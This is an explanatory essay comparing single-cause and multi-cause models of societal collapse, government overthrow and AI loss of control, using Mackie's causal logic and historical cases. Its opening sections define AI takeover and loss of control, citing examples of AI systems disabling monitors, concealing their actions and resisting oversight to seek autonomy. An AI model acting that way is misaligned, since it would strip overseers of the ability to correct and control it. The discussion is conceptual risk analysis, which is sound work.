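# Single-Driver and Multi-Factor Models of Societal Collapse and AI Takeover

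## What does it mean to say that a catastrophe has one cause or several?

Single-driver and multi-factor models are two ways to explain how societies, governments and human control over artificial intelligence (AI) fail. In a single-driver model, one factor causes the catastrophe once it is large enough, whatever the other conditions are. In a multi-factor model, the catastrophe requires several conditions that occur together or strengthen one another. Scholars of the ancient world have long argued in these terms about drought, invasion and bad rulers. AI safety researchers now have a similar debate about whether a single leap in AI capability would be enough to take control from humans, or whether much else would have to go wrong first.

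That argument is partly about evidence and partly a result of using the word "cause" loosely. A few definitions and elementary logic clear up most of the confusion.

### Collapse, loss of control and takeover

In *Theories and Models*, a survey of explanations for societal collapse, Roman (2023) follows the archaeologist Joseph Tainter in defining collapse as a rapid and large loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. Visible signs of complexity include specialised trades, elites who regulate political and economic life, the rule of law, monumental building, and a single political unit that holds a wide territory together. In a collapse these disappear or decline steeply, though most of the population may survive. A coup that leaves the courts and the tax office working is not a collapse, and on a strict reading, neither is a decline that takes many centuries.

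Writers broadly agree that loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop AI systems, but they agree on little more. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

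Loss of control is active if AI systems undermine control, for instance by disabling a monitor or concealing what they do. It is passive if people give control away by relying on the systems. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), passive loss of control happens when competition and trust in AI decisions lead people to delegate important choices, and those choices become more complex or opaque until nobody can practically oversee them. The definition in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, covers both kinds. Bengio and colleagues cover only the active kind in their chapter on loss of control.

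An AI takeover is narrower, meaning that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Uuk and colleagues study something close to it under the name "loss of control from power-seeking AI", in which systems resist oversight and strategically seek more autonomy, but a system can seek power without gaining it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) offers a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without bringing down the internet. An AI system could likewise spread irreversibly without gaining power over people. A society that drifted into passive loss of control might also never suffer a takeover, since it handed over its decisions willingly.

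These differences affect any count of causes, because a milder outcome usually needs fewer things to go wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. Its three levels are "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, which can be contained with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be. It also quotes a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control as any one of seven behaviours, including acting contrary to instructions and operating beyond the intended scope. Read literally, this definition covers a single program that disobeys an instruction. Bengio and colleagues consider a much graver outcome and name three factors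 that would all need to be present.

### Mackie's house fire

The standard tool for sorting out such causes comes from philosophy. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines that investigators trace a house fire to an electrical short circuit, and asks what they are claiming.

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the result follows whenever it holds. The investigators are plainly right to call the short circuit the cause of the fire, even though it was neither necessary nor sufficient. An overturned oil stove could have set the house alight instead, so the short circuit was not necessary. It was not sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with an efficient sprinkler in the right spot.

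On Mackie's account, they mean that the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were together enough to cause a fire, and that without the short circuit the other two would not have caused one. Mackie calls a cause like the short circuit "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", which he abbreviates to an INUS condition.

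The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (including when both hold), ¬ means "not", → means "is enough for" and ↔ means "exactly when". *P* is the fire, *A* the short circuit, *B* the flammable material and *C* the sprinkler. The remaining letters stand for the conditions involved in other possible fires.

*P* ↔ (*A* ∧ *B* ∧ ¬*C*) ∨ (*D* ∧ *E* ∧ *F*) ∨ (*G* ∧ *H* ∧ *I*) ∨ …

If *X* stands for the rest of the short circuit's package and *Y* for every other route to a fire, this shortens to *P* ↔ (*A* ∧ *X*) ∨ *Y*. Someone who says that *A* caused this fire usually means that *A* happened, that everything in *X* was in place, and that no route in *Y* was complete at the time.

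Mackie also allows for simpler cases. If *X* is empty, *A* is enough by itself. If *Y* is empty, there is only one route, and everything on it is necessary. The dispute between single-driver and multi-factor models is largely about whether *X* is empty.

That makes the single-driver claim the harder one to establish. As Mackie points out, an investigator can have good grounds for saying that *A* caused *P* without being able to list what *X* and *Y* contain. A historian can likewise show that a drought contributed to a collapse without specifying the other conditions involved. To say that the drought alone was enough, the historian has to show that none of those other conditions mattered, and a single comparable drought that the society survived counts heavily against that claim. Roman uses this sort of argument against catastrophe theories when he notes that Minoan Crete had been through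 earthquakes before without collapsing. A defender can reply that the earlier shocks were too small. That reply is fair if someone can measure the size of a shock independently of the damage it did. Otherwise "large enough" just means "large enough to have caused the collapse", and no case could count against the model.

A factor can also be necessary without being a single driver. Mackie's example is yellow fever. Nobody contracts it without the virus, but a person who has recovered from it or been immunised can receive the virus and stay well. Bengio and colleagues treat AI capability similarly, as necessary for their scenarios but not sufficient.

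### Trigger and vulnerability

The conditions that caused the house fire arose at different times. The flammable material may have been there for months and the house may never have had a sprinkler, but the short circuit took only an instant. A trigger is the event that starts a collapse at a particular moment, and a vulnerability is the prior state of a system that lets a trigger do great damage. Roman argues that most theories that attribute collapse to an outside shock leave out the vulnerability, which he calls fragility. Societies repeatedly face invasions, epidemics and bad harvests, so the shock alone does not explain why a particular one was fatal.

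Stix and colleagues apply the same division to AI. Their "state of vulnerability" is one in which highly advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once a "catalyst" appears. The catalyst can be misalignment, meaning that a system tends to act against the intentions of the people who built or use it, or an ordinary malfunction. Their model is *P* ↔ *V* ∧ (*M* ∨ *F*), where *V* is the vulnerability, *M* is misalignment and *F* is malfunction. They conclude that a society in state *V* would remain in a precarious position even if misalignment were completely solved, because a malfunction could still occur. The argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities.

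In this account, capability is part of the vulnerability. In stories of a fast takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within minutes to weeks, the jump in capability is the trigger. Growth in capability can therefore be either a vulnerability or a trigger, depending on how quickly it happens and what is already in place.

### The shapes a model can take

| Structure | In symbols | Example |
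|---|---|---|
| Single driver | *D* ≥ *d* → *P* | A volcano buries a town, however well the town governs itself. |
| Conjunctive (all conditions required) | *P* ↔ *A* ∧ *B* ∧ *C* | A safe opens only when three officials turn their keys. |
| Disjunctive (any condition enough) | *P* ↔ *A* ∨ *B* ∨ *C* | A chain parts if any one of its links breaks. |
| Mixed | *P* ↔ (*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ *C* | A barn burns if a spark meets dry straw, or if someone sets it alight on purpose. |
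| Build-up, then trigger | *P* at time *t* ↔ *V*(*t*) ≥ *v* ∧ *T*(*t*) | Snow piles up on a slope all winter until a skier crosses it. |

Lowercase *d* and *v* are thresholds, and *T*(*t*) means that a trigger occurs at time *t*. The last structure is a conjunction that also depends on timing, because the trigger has no effect until the build-up has gone far enough.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites well-known models of both kinds for AI risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six conditions that must all be true, while the AI researcher Nate Soares describes a set of conditions any one of which could cause catastrophe. The choice of model affects probability estimates, because catastrophe is at most as likely as the least likely condition if all are required, and at least as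 likely as the most likely condition if any one is enough. According to the entry, both models are simplifications, and real disasters are likely to combine them.

A conjunctive model of catastrophe is also a disjunctive model of safety, and vice versa. If catastrophe requires *A*, *B* and *C*, then the failure of any one of them is enough for safety: ¬*P* ↔ ¬*A* ∨ ¬*B* ∨ ¬*C*. Someone who accepts the conjunctive model can therefore look for the condition that is easiest to block, while someone who accepts the disjunctive model has to block them all.

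Neither formula specifies whether the conditions are independent. A common cause is one factor that makes several conditions hold at once. Mackie gives an example from cricket. A team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that the wicket-keeper would have taken. Either effect alone would have been enough to lose the team the match, and the injury caused both. Similarly, a conjunctive model with six conditions behaves much like a single-driver model if one development would bring about all six. A cascade is a different kind of dependence, in which each failure or defection makes the next more likely.

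The letters can stand for four factors that come up repeatedly when the system at risk is a society or a government. Scope is how much of a society, or how many of its systems, a crisis reaches. Speed is how fast the crisis develops compared with how fast institutions can respond. Elite cohesion is how much the people who hold political, economic and military power keep acting together. Security-force loyalty is how willing soldiers, police and militias are to obey orders to defend a government.

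### How many causes, and how fast

A single large cause need not work faster than many small ones. Roman observes that the loss of natural resources, a popular single-cause explanation for collapse, can be gradual or rapid. Soil can wear out over generations, while a drought can develop within a few years. A warehouse can burn down in minutes even if the fire required five conditions at once: a spark, dry stock, a dead alarm, a locked hydrant and a sleeping night watchman. Those conditions may have developed over years, or they may all have arisen that evening.

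Writing on AI often fails to separate how many causes a catastrophe has from whether it happens suddenly or gradually. According to *Signals in the Noise*, older work framed loss of control mainly as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not, while some newer work describes a gradual loss through drift and dependency. These views are usually called the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. But crossing a threshold can depend on several conditions, and drift can have a single source, such as competition between firms. An active loss of control can also be slow, as it would be if a system undermined its overseers over ten years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from accident analysis, separates the distinction between active and passive from the distinction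 between a quick, overt takeover and a gradual build-up to a trigger point.

### Why people who agree on the facts still disagree

Suppose two investigators agree on every detail of a fire. One reports that a short circuit caused it, while the other blames the landlord, who stacked paper against the fuse box and never installed a sprinkler.

On Mackie's account, a causal question implicitly compares one case with others, and he calls the range of cases the causal field. His example is a man's skin cancer. Exposure to radiation can explain why the man developed cancer now and not earlier in his life. It can't explain why he developed it when other exposed men did not, because everyone in that comparison was exposed. The same applies to the investigators' explanations of the house fire. The short circuit explains why the house burned tonight and not last week, while the paper and the missing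 sprinkler explain why this house burned and not the one next door, where the wiring also failed. Both answers are true. Mackie thinks it is largely arbitrary which features we treat as background and which as possible causes, as long as we don't treat the same feature as both at once.

In his later book, Mackie held that the core of our idea of a cause is that, in the circumstances, the effect would not have happened without it. The spark and the paper both pass this test, so it does not separate causes from mere conditions. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* lists that distinction among the problems he had to face straight away.

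The choice of field can turn a multi-factor model into a single-driver one. In a town where every house is full of dry paper and none has a sprinkler, a short circuit is enough to burn a house down. Similarly, a researcher who regards commercial pressure and careless deployment as fixed features of the world will tend to see AI capability as the only thing that matters. A researcher who thinks governments could change the pressure and the deployment will count three factors. The two could draw the same diagram and still have a substantive disagreement about whether its background could realistically have been different.

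People can also disagree about whether the trigger was replaceable. Mackie discusses a crime that Smith and Jones commit on behalf of a criminal organisation. Had they not done it, the head of the organisation would have sent others. Mackie still counts their actions as the cause, but grants that one might add the organisation's existence as a deeper cause. Arresting Smith and Jones beforehand would have changed little except who committed the crime. People who blame the background for a collapse are often claiming that similar triggers are common, and that if this one had failed, another would have caused the collapse. Unlike the choice of field, this claim can be supported or refuted by the record of past fires, revolts or software failures.

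## Did past societies collapse from one cause or from several?

Scholars who compare ancient collapses mostly accept that a drought, invasion or revolt came at the end. They disagree about what had weakened the society beforehand and whether that weakness had one source or several.

### Four theories

Joseph Tainter's theory comes closest to a single-driver explanation. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials, soldiers and specialised trades. Each addition takes food and labour to maintain, and the return on further additions falls. Roman repeats Tainter's figure that the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers and three times the investment in 1958 to match its 1946 total of patent applications. Rome's early conquests brought in so much wealth that its citizens stopped paying taxes.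 Later wars cost more than they brought in, and emperors debased the coinage to cover the difference. A state in that position spends most of its resources on upkeep and has little left for the next emergency.

This is a build-up followed by a trigger, but almost any trigger will do:

*P* at time *t* ↔ *V*(*t*) ≥ *v* ∧ (*T*₁(*t*) ∨ *T*₂(*t*) ∨ *T*₃(*t*) ∨ …)

Invasions and bad harvests recur, so a state that stays above the threshold will eventually face one. Collapse in any given year still requires both the build-up and a shock of this kind, but over a few centuries the build-up is almost enough by itself.

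Jared Diamond, in *Collapse* (2005), lists five sets of factors: environmental damage by people, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of friendly trading partners, and the society's response to its problems. He says that any of the first four may be unimportant in a particular case, but the response always matters. In his scheme, roughly, a society collapses when it faces at least one of the first four and its response fails. But unless someone can judge a response without knowing whether the society collapsed, saying that the response failed adds little to saying that the society collapsed.

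Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory joins three pressures. As Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, explain, these are falling living standards for most people, too many rich and ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a state that is running out of money and legitimacy. Turchin, one of their co-authors, multiplies an index for each in his own book *Ages of Discord* (2016):

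*Ψ* = *M* × *E* × *S*

Here *M* is popular distress, *E* is elite rivalry, *S* is the state's fiscal trouble and *Ψ* is the overall pressure towards instability. Because the terms multiply, *Ψ* stays near zero if any one of them is near zero, so the model comes close to requiring all three. But the three are far from independent. Population growth and unequal wealth depress living standards and raise the stakes of elite competition, and both of these effects then strain the state. Where population growth drives all three terms, the theory is in effect a single-driver model.

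Even if Turchin is right, internal pressure may not be what ends most states. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated Old World history with a model in which every farming state is subject to these pressures. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed internally, and neighbours annexed the rest. All the largest empires collapsed internally, mainly because few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

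Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) emphasises inequality. It describes early states as hierarchies of domination, which arose where rulers could seize and store a resource such as grain, monopolise weapons, and stop people from leaving. Kemp argues that rulers extract more over time, which increases inequality and leaves the society fragile enough for a drought or a rival to destroy it. His theory has the same structure as Tainter's, but the vulnerability is inequality rather than complexity. A complex but fairly equal society should therefore be fragile if Tainter is right and durable if Kemp is. Hoyer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 26 settlements in ancient Mexico and its neighbours that favours Kemp's theory. Settlements with more shared public infrastructure, such as open plazas and accessible temples, tended to stay at their peak for longer. However, the sample is small,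 and a longer-lived settlement also has more time to build plazas.

### How inequality brings down a modelled state

Inequality alone does not explain why a state would fall suddenly rather than lose its discontented groups one at a time. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) addresses this with a mathematical model of a state made up of competing factions.

Every faction produces the same amount, taken here as 1 unit, and holds a share of political power. Each round, it chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators pool what they produce and divide it in proportion to power, so the strong receive more than they put in and the weak receive less. If *n* factions cooperate, a cooperator with power *p* receives *n* × *p* ÷ (the total power of all cooperators). A defector keeps its own unit minus a penalty *w*, or 1 − *w*. Each faction picks the option that gives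 it more, assuming that no other faction will change its choice.

Suppose five factions each produce 100 sacks of grain, and a faction that defects loses 38 of its sacks. A faction will then defect if its share falls below 62 sacks. The leader holds 44% of the power, and the others hold 17%, 14%, 13% and 12%.

| Factions cooperating | Leader (44%) | 17% | 14% | 13% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
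| 5 | 220 | 85 | 70 | 65 | 60, leaves |
| 4 | 200 | 77 | 64 | 59, leaves | – |
| 3 | 176 | 68 | 56, leaves | – | – |
| 2 | 144 | 56, leaves | – | – | – |

At the start, only the weakest faction has a reason to leave. But it contributes 100 sacks and receives 60, so its departure leaves the others with 40 fewer sacks. That pushes the next faction below the line, and the state collapses. If the shares were instead 36%, 19%, 18%, 15% and 12%, the weakest faction would still leave, but the next weakest would receive 68 sacks and stay, as would everyone else.

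After each round, each faction's power grows in proportion to what it received, with a bonus if it defected, and the model rescales the shares to add up to one. The strong therefore get steadily stronger while everyone cooperates. Defections even out the shares until factions again gain more by cooperating, and the cycle restarts. A failed cascade of defections takes the most power from the weaker factions that stayed loyal, which makes the next cascade more likely to succeed. The modelled state is least stable when its leader is most powerful. Lawson and Oak point out that Alexander's empire and the Mongol empire both broke up soon after reaching their greatest extent.

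They varied the assumptions to test whether the pattern held. Small random disturbances made no difference, moderate ones made the timing unpredictable, and large ones prevented states from forming or collapsing in a coordinated way.

Inequality seems to act as a single driver in the model, which includes no drought or invader, because the other conditions are in the background, in Mackie's terms: power always turns into wealth, rebels always gain standing, and the leader never shares more to keep the peace. Lawson and Oak acknowledge that a state could escape the cycle by deliberately limiting inequality. They also represent force only as lost resources, so no army crushes a revolt. By "collapse" they mean serious internal unrest, which a society's institutions might survive. They chose their historical examples to illustrate the model and say they have not tested it against an unbiased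 sample. The model shows that growing inequality could cause sudden collapse without any outside shock, but not that it did so in any real empire.

### The end of the Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, several powers of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades of one another. Fire destroyed the palaces at Mycenae and Pylos in Greece, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, and the rich Syrian port of Ugarit burned and never recovered. The archaeologist Eric Cline titled his book on these events *1177 B.C.* (2014, revised 2021), but Kemp (2024) notes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the year is only a rough marker for a process that took decades.

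The evidence for drought is now very good. Sturt Manning and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a severe drought lasting several years struck around 1198–1196 BC, about when the Hittite state ended. They studied the rings and carbon isotopes of juniper trees, which record dry years. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* also describes this method. Written sources mention hunger too. The pharaoh Merneptah, who reigned in the years before this drought, claimed to have sent grain to keep the Hittites alive.

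That inscription also shows why drought alone is a weak explanation. The Hittites had been short of food before and had survived by importing it. Hoyer and colleagues name other societies that survived this period, including New Kingdom Egypt and the Phoenician cities of the Levantine coast. The Phoenician cities are the better comparison because they were just down the coast from Ugarit, whereas the Nile floods with rain that falls in East Africa, so a drought in Anatolia need not mean one in Egypt.

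The main evidence for invasion is a set of inscriptions and reliefs at Medinet Habu, the temple of Ramesses III. They show him defeating the "Sea Peoples", a coalition that had supposedly overrun the Hittites and others. He had every reason to exaggerate the enemy he had beaten. A letter from the last king of Ugarit is harder to dismiss. In it, he complains that enemy ships have burned his towns while his own troops and ships are away. But raiders from the sea do not easily explain the fall of Hattusa, the Hittite capital. It was deep inland, and most of its inhabitants seem to have left before it burned. Egypt also fought the same enemy and survived. Some of the raiders may have been fleeing hunger, which would make the invasion partly a result of the drought.

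The evidence for other explanations is weaker. Excavators have found earthquake damage at Mycenae and Tiryns, but people in the region had rebuilt after earthquakes many times. Some scholars suspect revolts. A palace that burned while the houses around it stood could have been attacked by rebels, but also by raiders who knew where the valuables were.

Trade mattered mainly because it spread the damage from other causes. Bronze requires copper and tin, which rarely occur together. A merchant ship that sank off southern Turkey around 1300 BC was carrying about ten tonnes of copper and one of tin. Palaces that depended on such cargoes, or on foreign grain, could suffer badly from a disaster elsewhere.

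Cline concludes that none of these causes would have been enough on its own, but that together they multiplied one another's effects. For the Hittites, this suggests that several harvests failed in a row when they had also lost the imports that had covered earlier failures. A defender of the single-driver view could still reply that drought caused everything else, because it drove people to sea, they turned to raiding, and the raids stopped the grain ships. The order of events would help settle this. If shipping was already in trouble before 1198 BC, drought did not cause that trouble. But the order is hard to establish, because tree rings can date a dry spell to within a few years and archaeologists can rarely date a burned city that closely.

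### What larger samples show

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues examined 324 premodern states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. A state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. If shocks arrived at random and states never became more or less fragile, the risk would be the same every year. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the team found a similar pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of past societies.

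The rise in risk with age suggests that something builds up inside states, and it counts against the idea that shocks alone determine when they fall. Tim Kohler, a co-author, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on a society's internal dynamics. The curve doesn't show whether the build-up is Tainter's complexity, Kemp's inequality, Turchin's three pressures or soil erosion, because any of them could make the risk rise with age.

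There are reasons for caution even about that. An earlier study of 42 empires, which Kemp summarises, found that the risk was constant. Kemp built the MOROS dataset of state lifespans that Scheffer and colleagues used, and he included only states with institutions that did not depend on the ruler's charisma. This could exclude young states that fell apart when their founder died, and so make the early risk look too low. He also says that an "end" in MOROS can be a coup or a change of dynasty as well as a full collapse. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the dataset, offers versions with different definitions, one of which requires the loss of independence for 25 years. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that the researchers left out states after 1800 partly because many still exist and partly because modern states work so differently.

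Hoyer and colleagues ask why similar shocks had different results. They score a sample of 169 past crises by how many of 13 bad outcomes occurred, including civil war, mass mortality and the killing of elites. They find that environmental stress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe crisis. Tang China and Romanov Russia fell without an obvious climate shock, while the Mughal Empire, Ptolemaic Egypt and Ashikaga Japan each survived a major drought.

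The best evidence for multi-factor models comes from comparing the two halves of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911. Both halves had serious droughts and famines. In the first half, state granaries distributed food and there was little turmoil. By the nineteenth century, the population had outgrown the land, corruption had ruined the granaries, and the examination system was turning away large numbers of ambitious men. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, failed the examinations five times and went on to lead the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history. Natural shocks similar to the earlier ones now had far worse results. The comparison is imperfect because the later Qing also faced pressure from Britain and other foreign powers.

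The Ottoman Empire fits less well. In the 1590s, it suffered the worst drought in its history while local elites were in revolt, and parts of the empire lost half their population or more, but the state survived. Hoyer and colleagues credit its water and food distribution systems, the easing of rural overcrowding by mass death, and a state that remained strong and cohesive. However, their evidence of that strength is that the state suppressed the rebellions, which is part of the survival they are trying to explain, so this part of their explanation is circular.

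### Can anyone refute a multi-factor explanation?

That slip points to a general weakness of multi-factor explanations, which can fit every case if they include enough conditions. A historian who finds that drought does not separate the societies that fell from those that survived can add elite rivalry, and then corruption or bad luck if that fails too. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, which a sample of a few hundred states might cover. Ten conditions allow 1,024, more than twice the number of states in MOROS. Roman, who favours multi-factor accounts, agrees that a list of factors alone explains little, and wants theorists to specify how each factor affects the others.

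Turchin's version can be tested because it names its conditions. It would be in doubt if states often fell while one of his three pressures was low, or often stayed calm while all three were high. The second kind of case is hard to find in a database of crises, which includes few quiet decades. Scholars have also written far more about famous collapses than about societies that endured the same stresses, so nobody knows how often societies survived a supposedly fatal combination. More data would help, but *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, which uses the Seshat databank, found it still too small to test one proposed explanation, that some societies collapsed because they never learned to process enough information.

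Researchers have rejected individual factors as explanations. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, singles out a study in which Kondor and Turchin tested whether exhausted soil could explain the booms and busts of early farming populations and concluded that it could not. Single-driver claims are also easier to refute than multi-factor ones, because a society that survived a major drought is evidence that drought alone does not cause collapse. The evidence against drought as a sufficient cause is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of conditions to replace it.

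An explanation with several factors does not always require several things to go wrong. According to *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland*, the new Polish state of the tenth century could stabilise only if its rulers built political, cultural and economic networks at the same time, which they failed to do. If the state needed all three, the lack of any one was enough to bring it down.

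In *Understanding Collapse* (2017), Guy Middleton rejects the search for one grand theory and observes that explanations follow fashion. A century ago scholars often blamed migrations, while recent ones tend to blame climate and environmental damage. He thinks that Tainter wrote his longer case studies to confirm his own theory, and that Diamond selected and told his with an environmental slant. The statistics also omit most of the cases that such writers debate most. Kemp excluded the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus civilisation and Easter Island from MOROS because it was unclear whether they counted as states or when they began and ended.

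Middleton also questions whether "collapse" describes one kind of event. Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, lost population and power in the ninth century AD. Some scholars treat this as the collapse of a civilisation, caused by drought and war, but Hoyer and colleagues point out that other towns in the valley grew at the same time, some in its driest parts, and that Zapotec language and religion continued for centuries. Many residents apparently just moved away, perhaps to escape rulers who had begun to build themselves larger houses.

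## When does a government fall, and how much depends on elites and soldiers?

Governments fall far more often than whole societies collapse, and there is better evidence about why. Political scientists have talked to officers who joined coups and to officers who put them down, which is impossible for ancient collapses such as Hattusa's. Much of the research concerns four conditions: the scope of unrest, its speed, elite cohesion and security-force loyalty.

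### How each condition works

Widespread unrest is harder to suppress, partly because the police must cover more places. A government with 50,000 riot police can send 5,000 to each of ten towns, but only 100 to each if 500 towns rise on the same day. Widespread unrest also reaches people the state depends on, such as dockers, lorry drivers and tax officials, and is more likely to include soldiers' relatives.

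Speed matters because a government needs time to learn what is happening, agree on a response and move its forces. It may also need time to pay them, replace commanders it distrusts or offer concessions. If a revolt moves faster than this, the troops may end up defending a capital that rebels have already cut off. Speed can also favour the government. If it shuts down the internet and arrests the organisers within a day or two, people in one city may never learn that the next city rose too.

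Elite cohesion determines whether the state acts as one organisation. Ministers, generals, judges and rich backers control the money, the orders and the broadcasts. When they split, officers receive contradictory orders, and anyone who wants to desert has a rival faction to join. Shared beliefs can hold an elite together, and so can the fear of prison or execution under a new government.

Security-force loyalty concerns whether soldiers carry out the orders passed down to them. Soldiers can change sides, go home, or stay at their posts and shoot over people's heads. They may obey because of pay, conviction or fear of punishment, none of which would matter to an automated force. Soldiers who have fired on crowds also have reason to fear revenge, so a massacre can bind them more closely to the government that ordered it.

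### Goldstone's list and Chorley's rule

In *Revolutions* (2014), the sociologist Jack Goldstone lists five conditions that together make a revolution likely: economic or fiscal strain, growing opposition among elites, widespread anger at injustice, a persuasive shared story of resistance, and favourable international relations. He argues that when all five coincide, a society is in an unstable equilibrium, and a fairly small incident can trigger a revolution.

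His list includes elite cohesion directly, and anger and a shared story both affect the scope of unrest. Fiscal strain can weaken loyalty because unpaid soldiers are unreliable. International relations matter because a foreign ally may or may not send troops to save a government. The list omits speed and has no separate entry for soldiers.

An older tradition gives the most weight to soldiers. Katharine Chorley argued in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) that no insurrection can win against a professional army that uses its full strength. D. E. H. Russell tested a similar idea in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974), which compares rebellions in fifteen countries. She scored how disloyal the armed forces became, how early, and in what numbers, and concluded that a mass rebellion needs some of this disloyalty to succeed.

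Under Chorley's rule, a government survives if its forces stay loyal, so it can fall only if some of them are disloyal. Disloyalty may not be enough to bring it down, because the loyal units may defeat those that mutiny. The rule is also hard to refute. If rebels beat an army that never changed sides, a defender can say that the army did not use its full strength, perhaps because the government was afraid to give the order.

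### Defections and the success of protest campaigns

The best-known statistics on when governments fall come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth began the project suspecting that only violence achieved major change, according to *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (Harvard Gazette, 2019).

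A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Defection meant a large, systematic breakdown in carrying out the government's orders, so a few desertions did not count.

In the 2008 study, defections multiplied the odds of success by about 46 among nonviolent campaigns but had no statistically significant effect among violent ones. A nonviolent campaign with odds of 1 to 2 without defections would have odds of 23 to 1 with them. The estimate for nonviolent campaigns rests on only 94 campaigns, so its direction is more reliable than its size. E-International Relations' review of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports that defections raised the probability of success by 60 per cent.

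Another result is hard to reconcile with Chorley and Russell's arguments. Large-scale defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and two-thirds of the successful violent ones won against loyal forces.

Some of these counterexamples are weak. Stephan and Chenoweth note that in many of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, civilians and officials may have shifted their loyalty when soldiers did not. A government that has lost its officials may never order the army to shoot. An occupying power can also give up a territory while its army still obeys. East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia in 1999, after years of foreign pressure and the fall of the dictator Suharto. Indonesian-backed militias then devastated the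 territory, which suggests that the occupiers had not changed sides.

The more serious problem is that the data record only whether defections happened at any point before a campaign ended, so the defections may have come after the government had effectively lost. Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design cannot establish causality. They also acknowledge that the sample probably omits nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed at the start, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it was.

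The size of a campaign and the loyalty of the regime's supporters seem to be connected. In his notes on the book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Levine reports that 60% of larger nonviolent campaigns achieved defections. He also describes how campaigns can succeed through the elite. Rulers have good reason to fear giving up power, since many of their predecessors faced firing squads. A movement disciplined enough to stay nonviolent can more credibly promise to spare them, which makes them more willing to negotiate.

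### Coups and what officers expect of one another

In a coup, the soldiers themselves are the threat. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied what happens once a coup begins. He used data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with participants. The book covers seven attempts in Ghana in detail, as well as the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

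Singh considers a coup a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. He rejects the common views that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and to protect their men.

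An example with invented numbers shows why an officer's political preferences can matter little in a coup. Suppose being on the winning side is worth 10 to him if he likes that side and 8 if he does not. Being on the losing side is worth −20, because the winners will jail or shoot him. If he prefers the government, he should still join the coup once he thinks its chance of success is above 52%. If he prefers the plotters, he should join at 48%. His politics move the threshold by only four percentage points, while a convincing radio broadcast might move his estimate of the coup's chances by fifty. Protesters face a similar choice, since joining a crowd is safer when many others do.

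This explains why plotters try to seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. It also explains how the side with more guns can lose. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters were stronger than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were abandoning the plotters in large numbers (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on parliament at the last moment.

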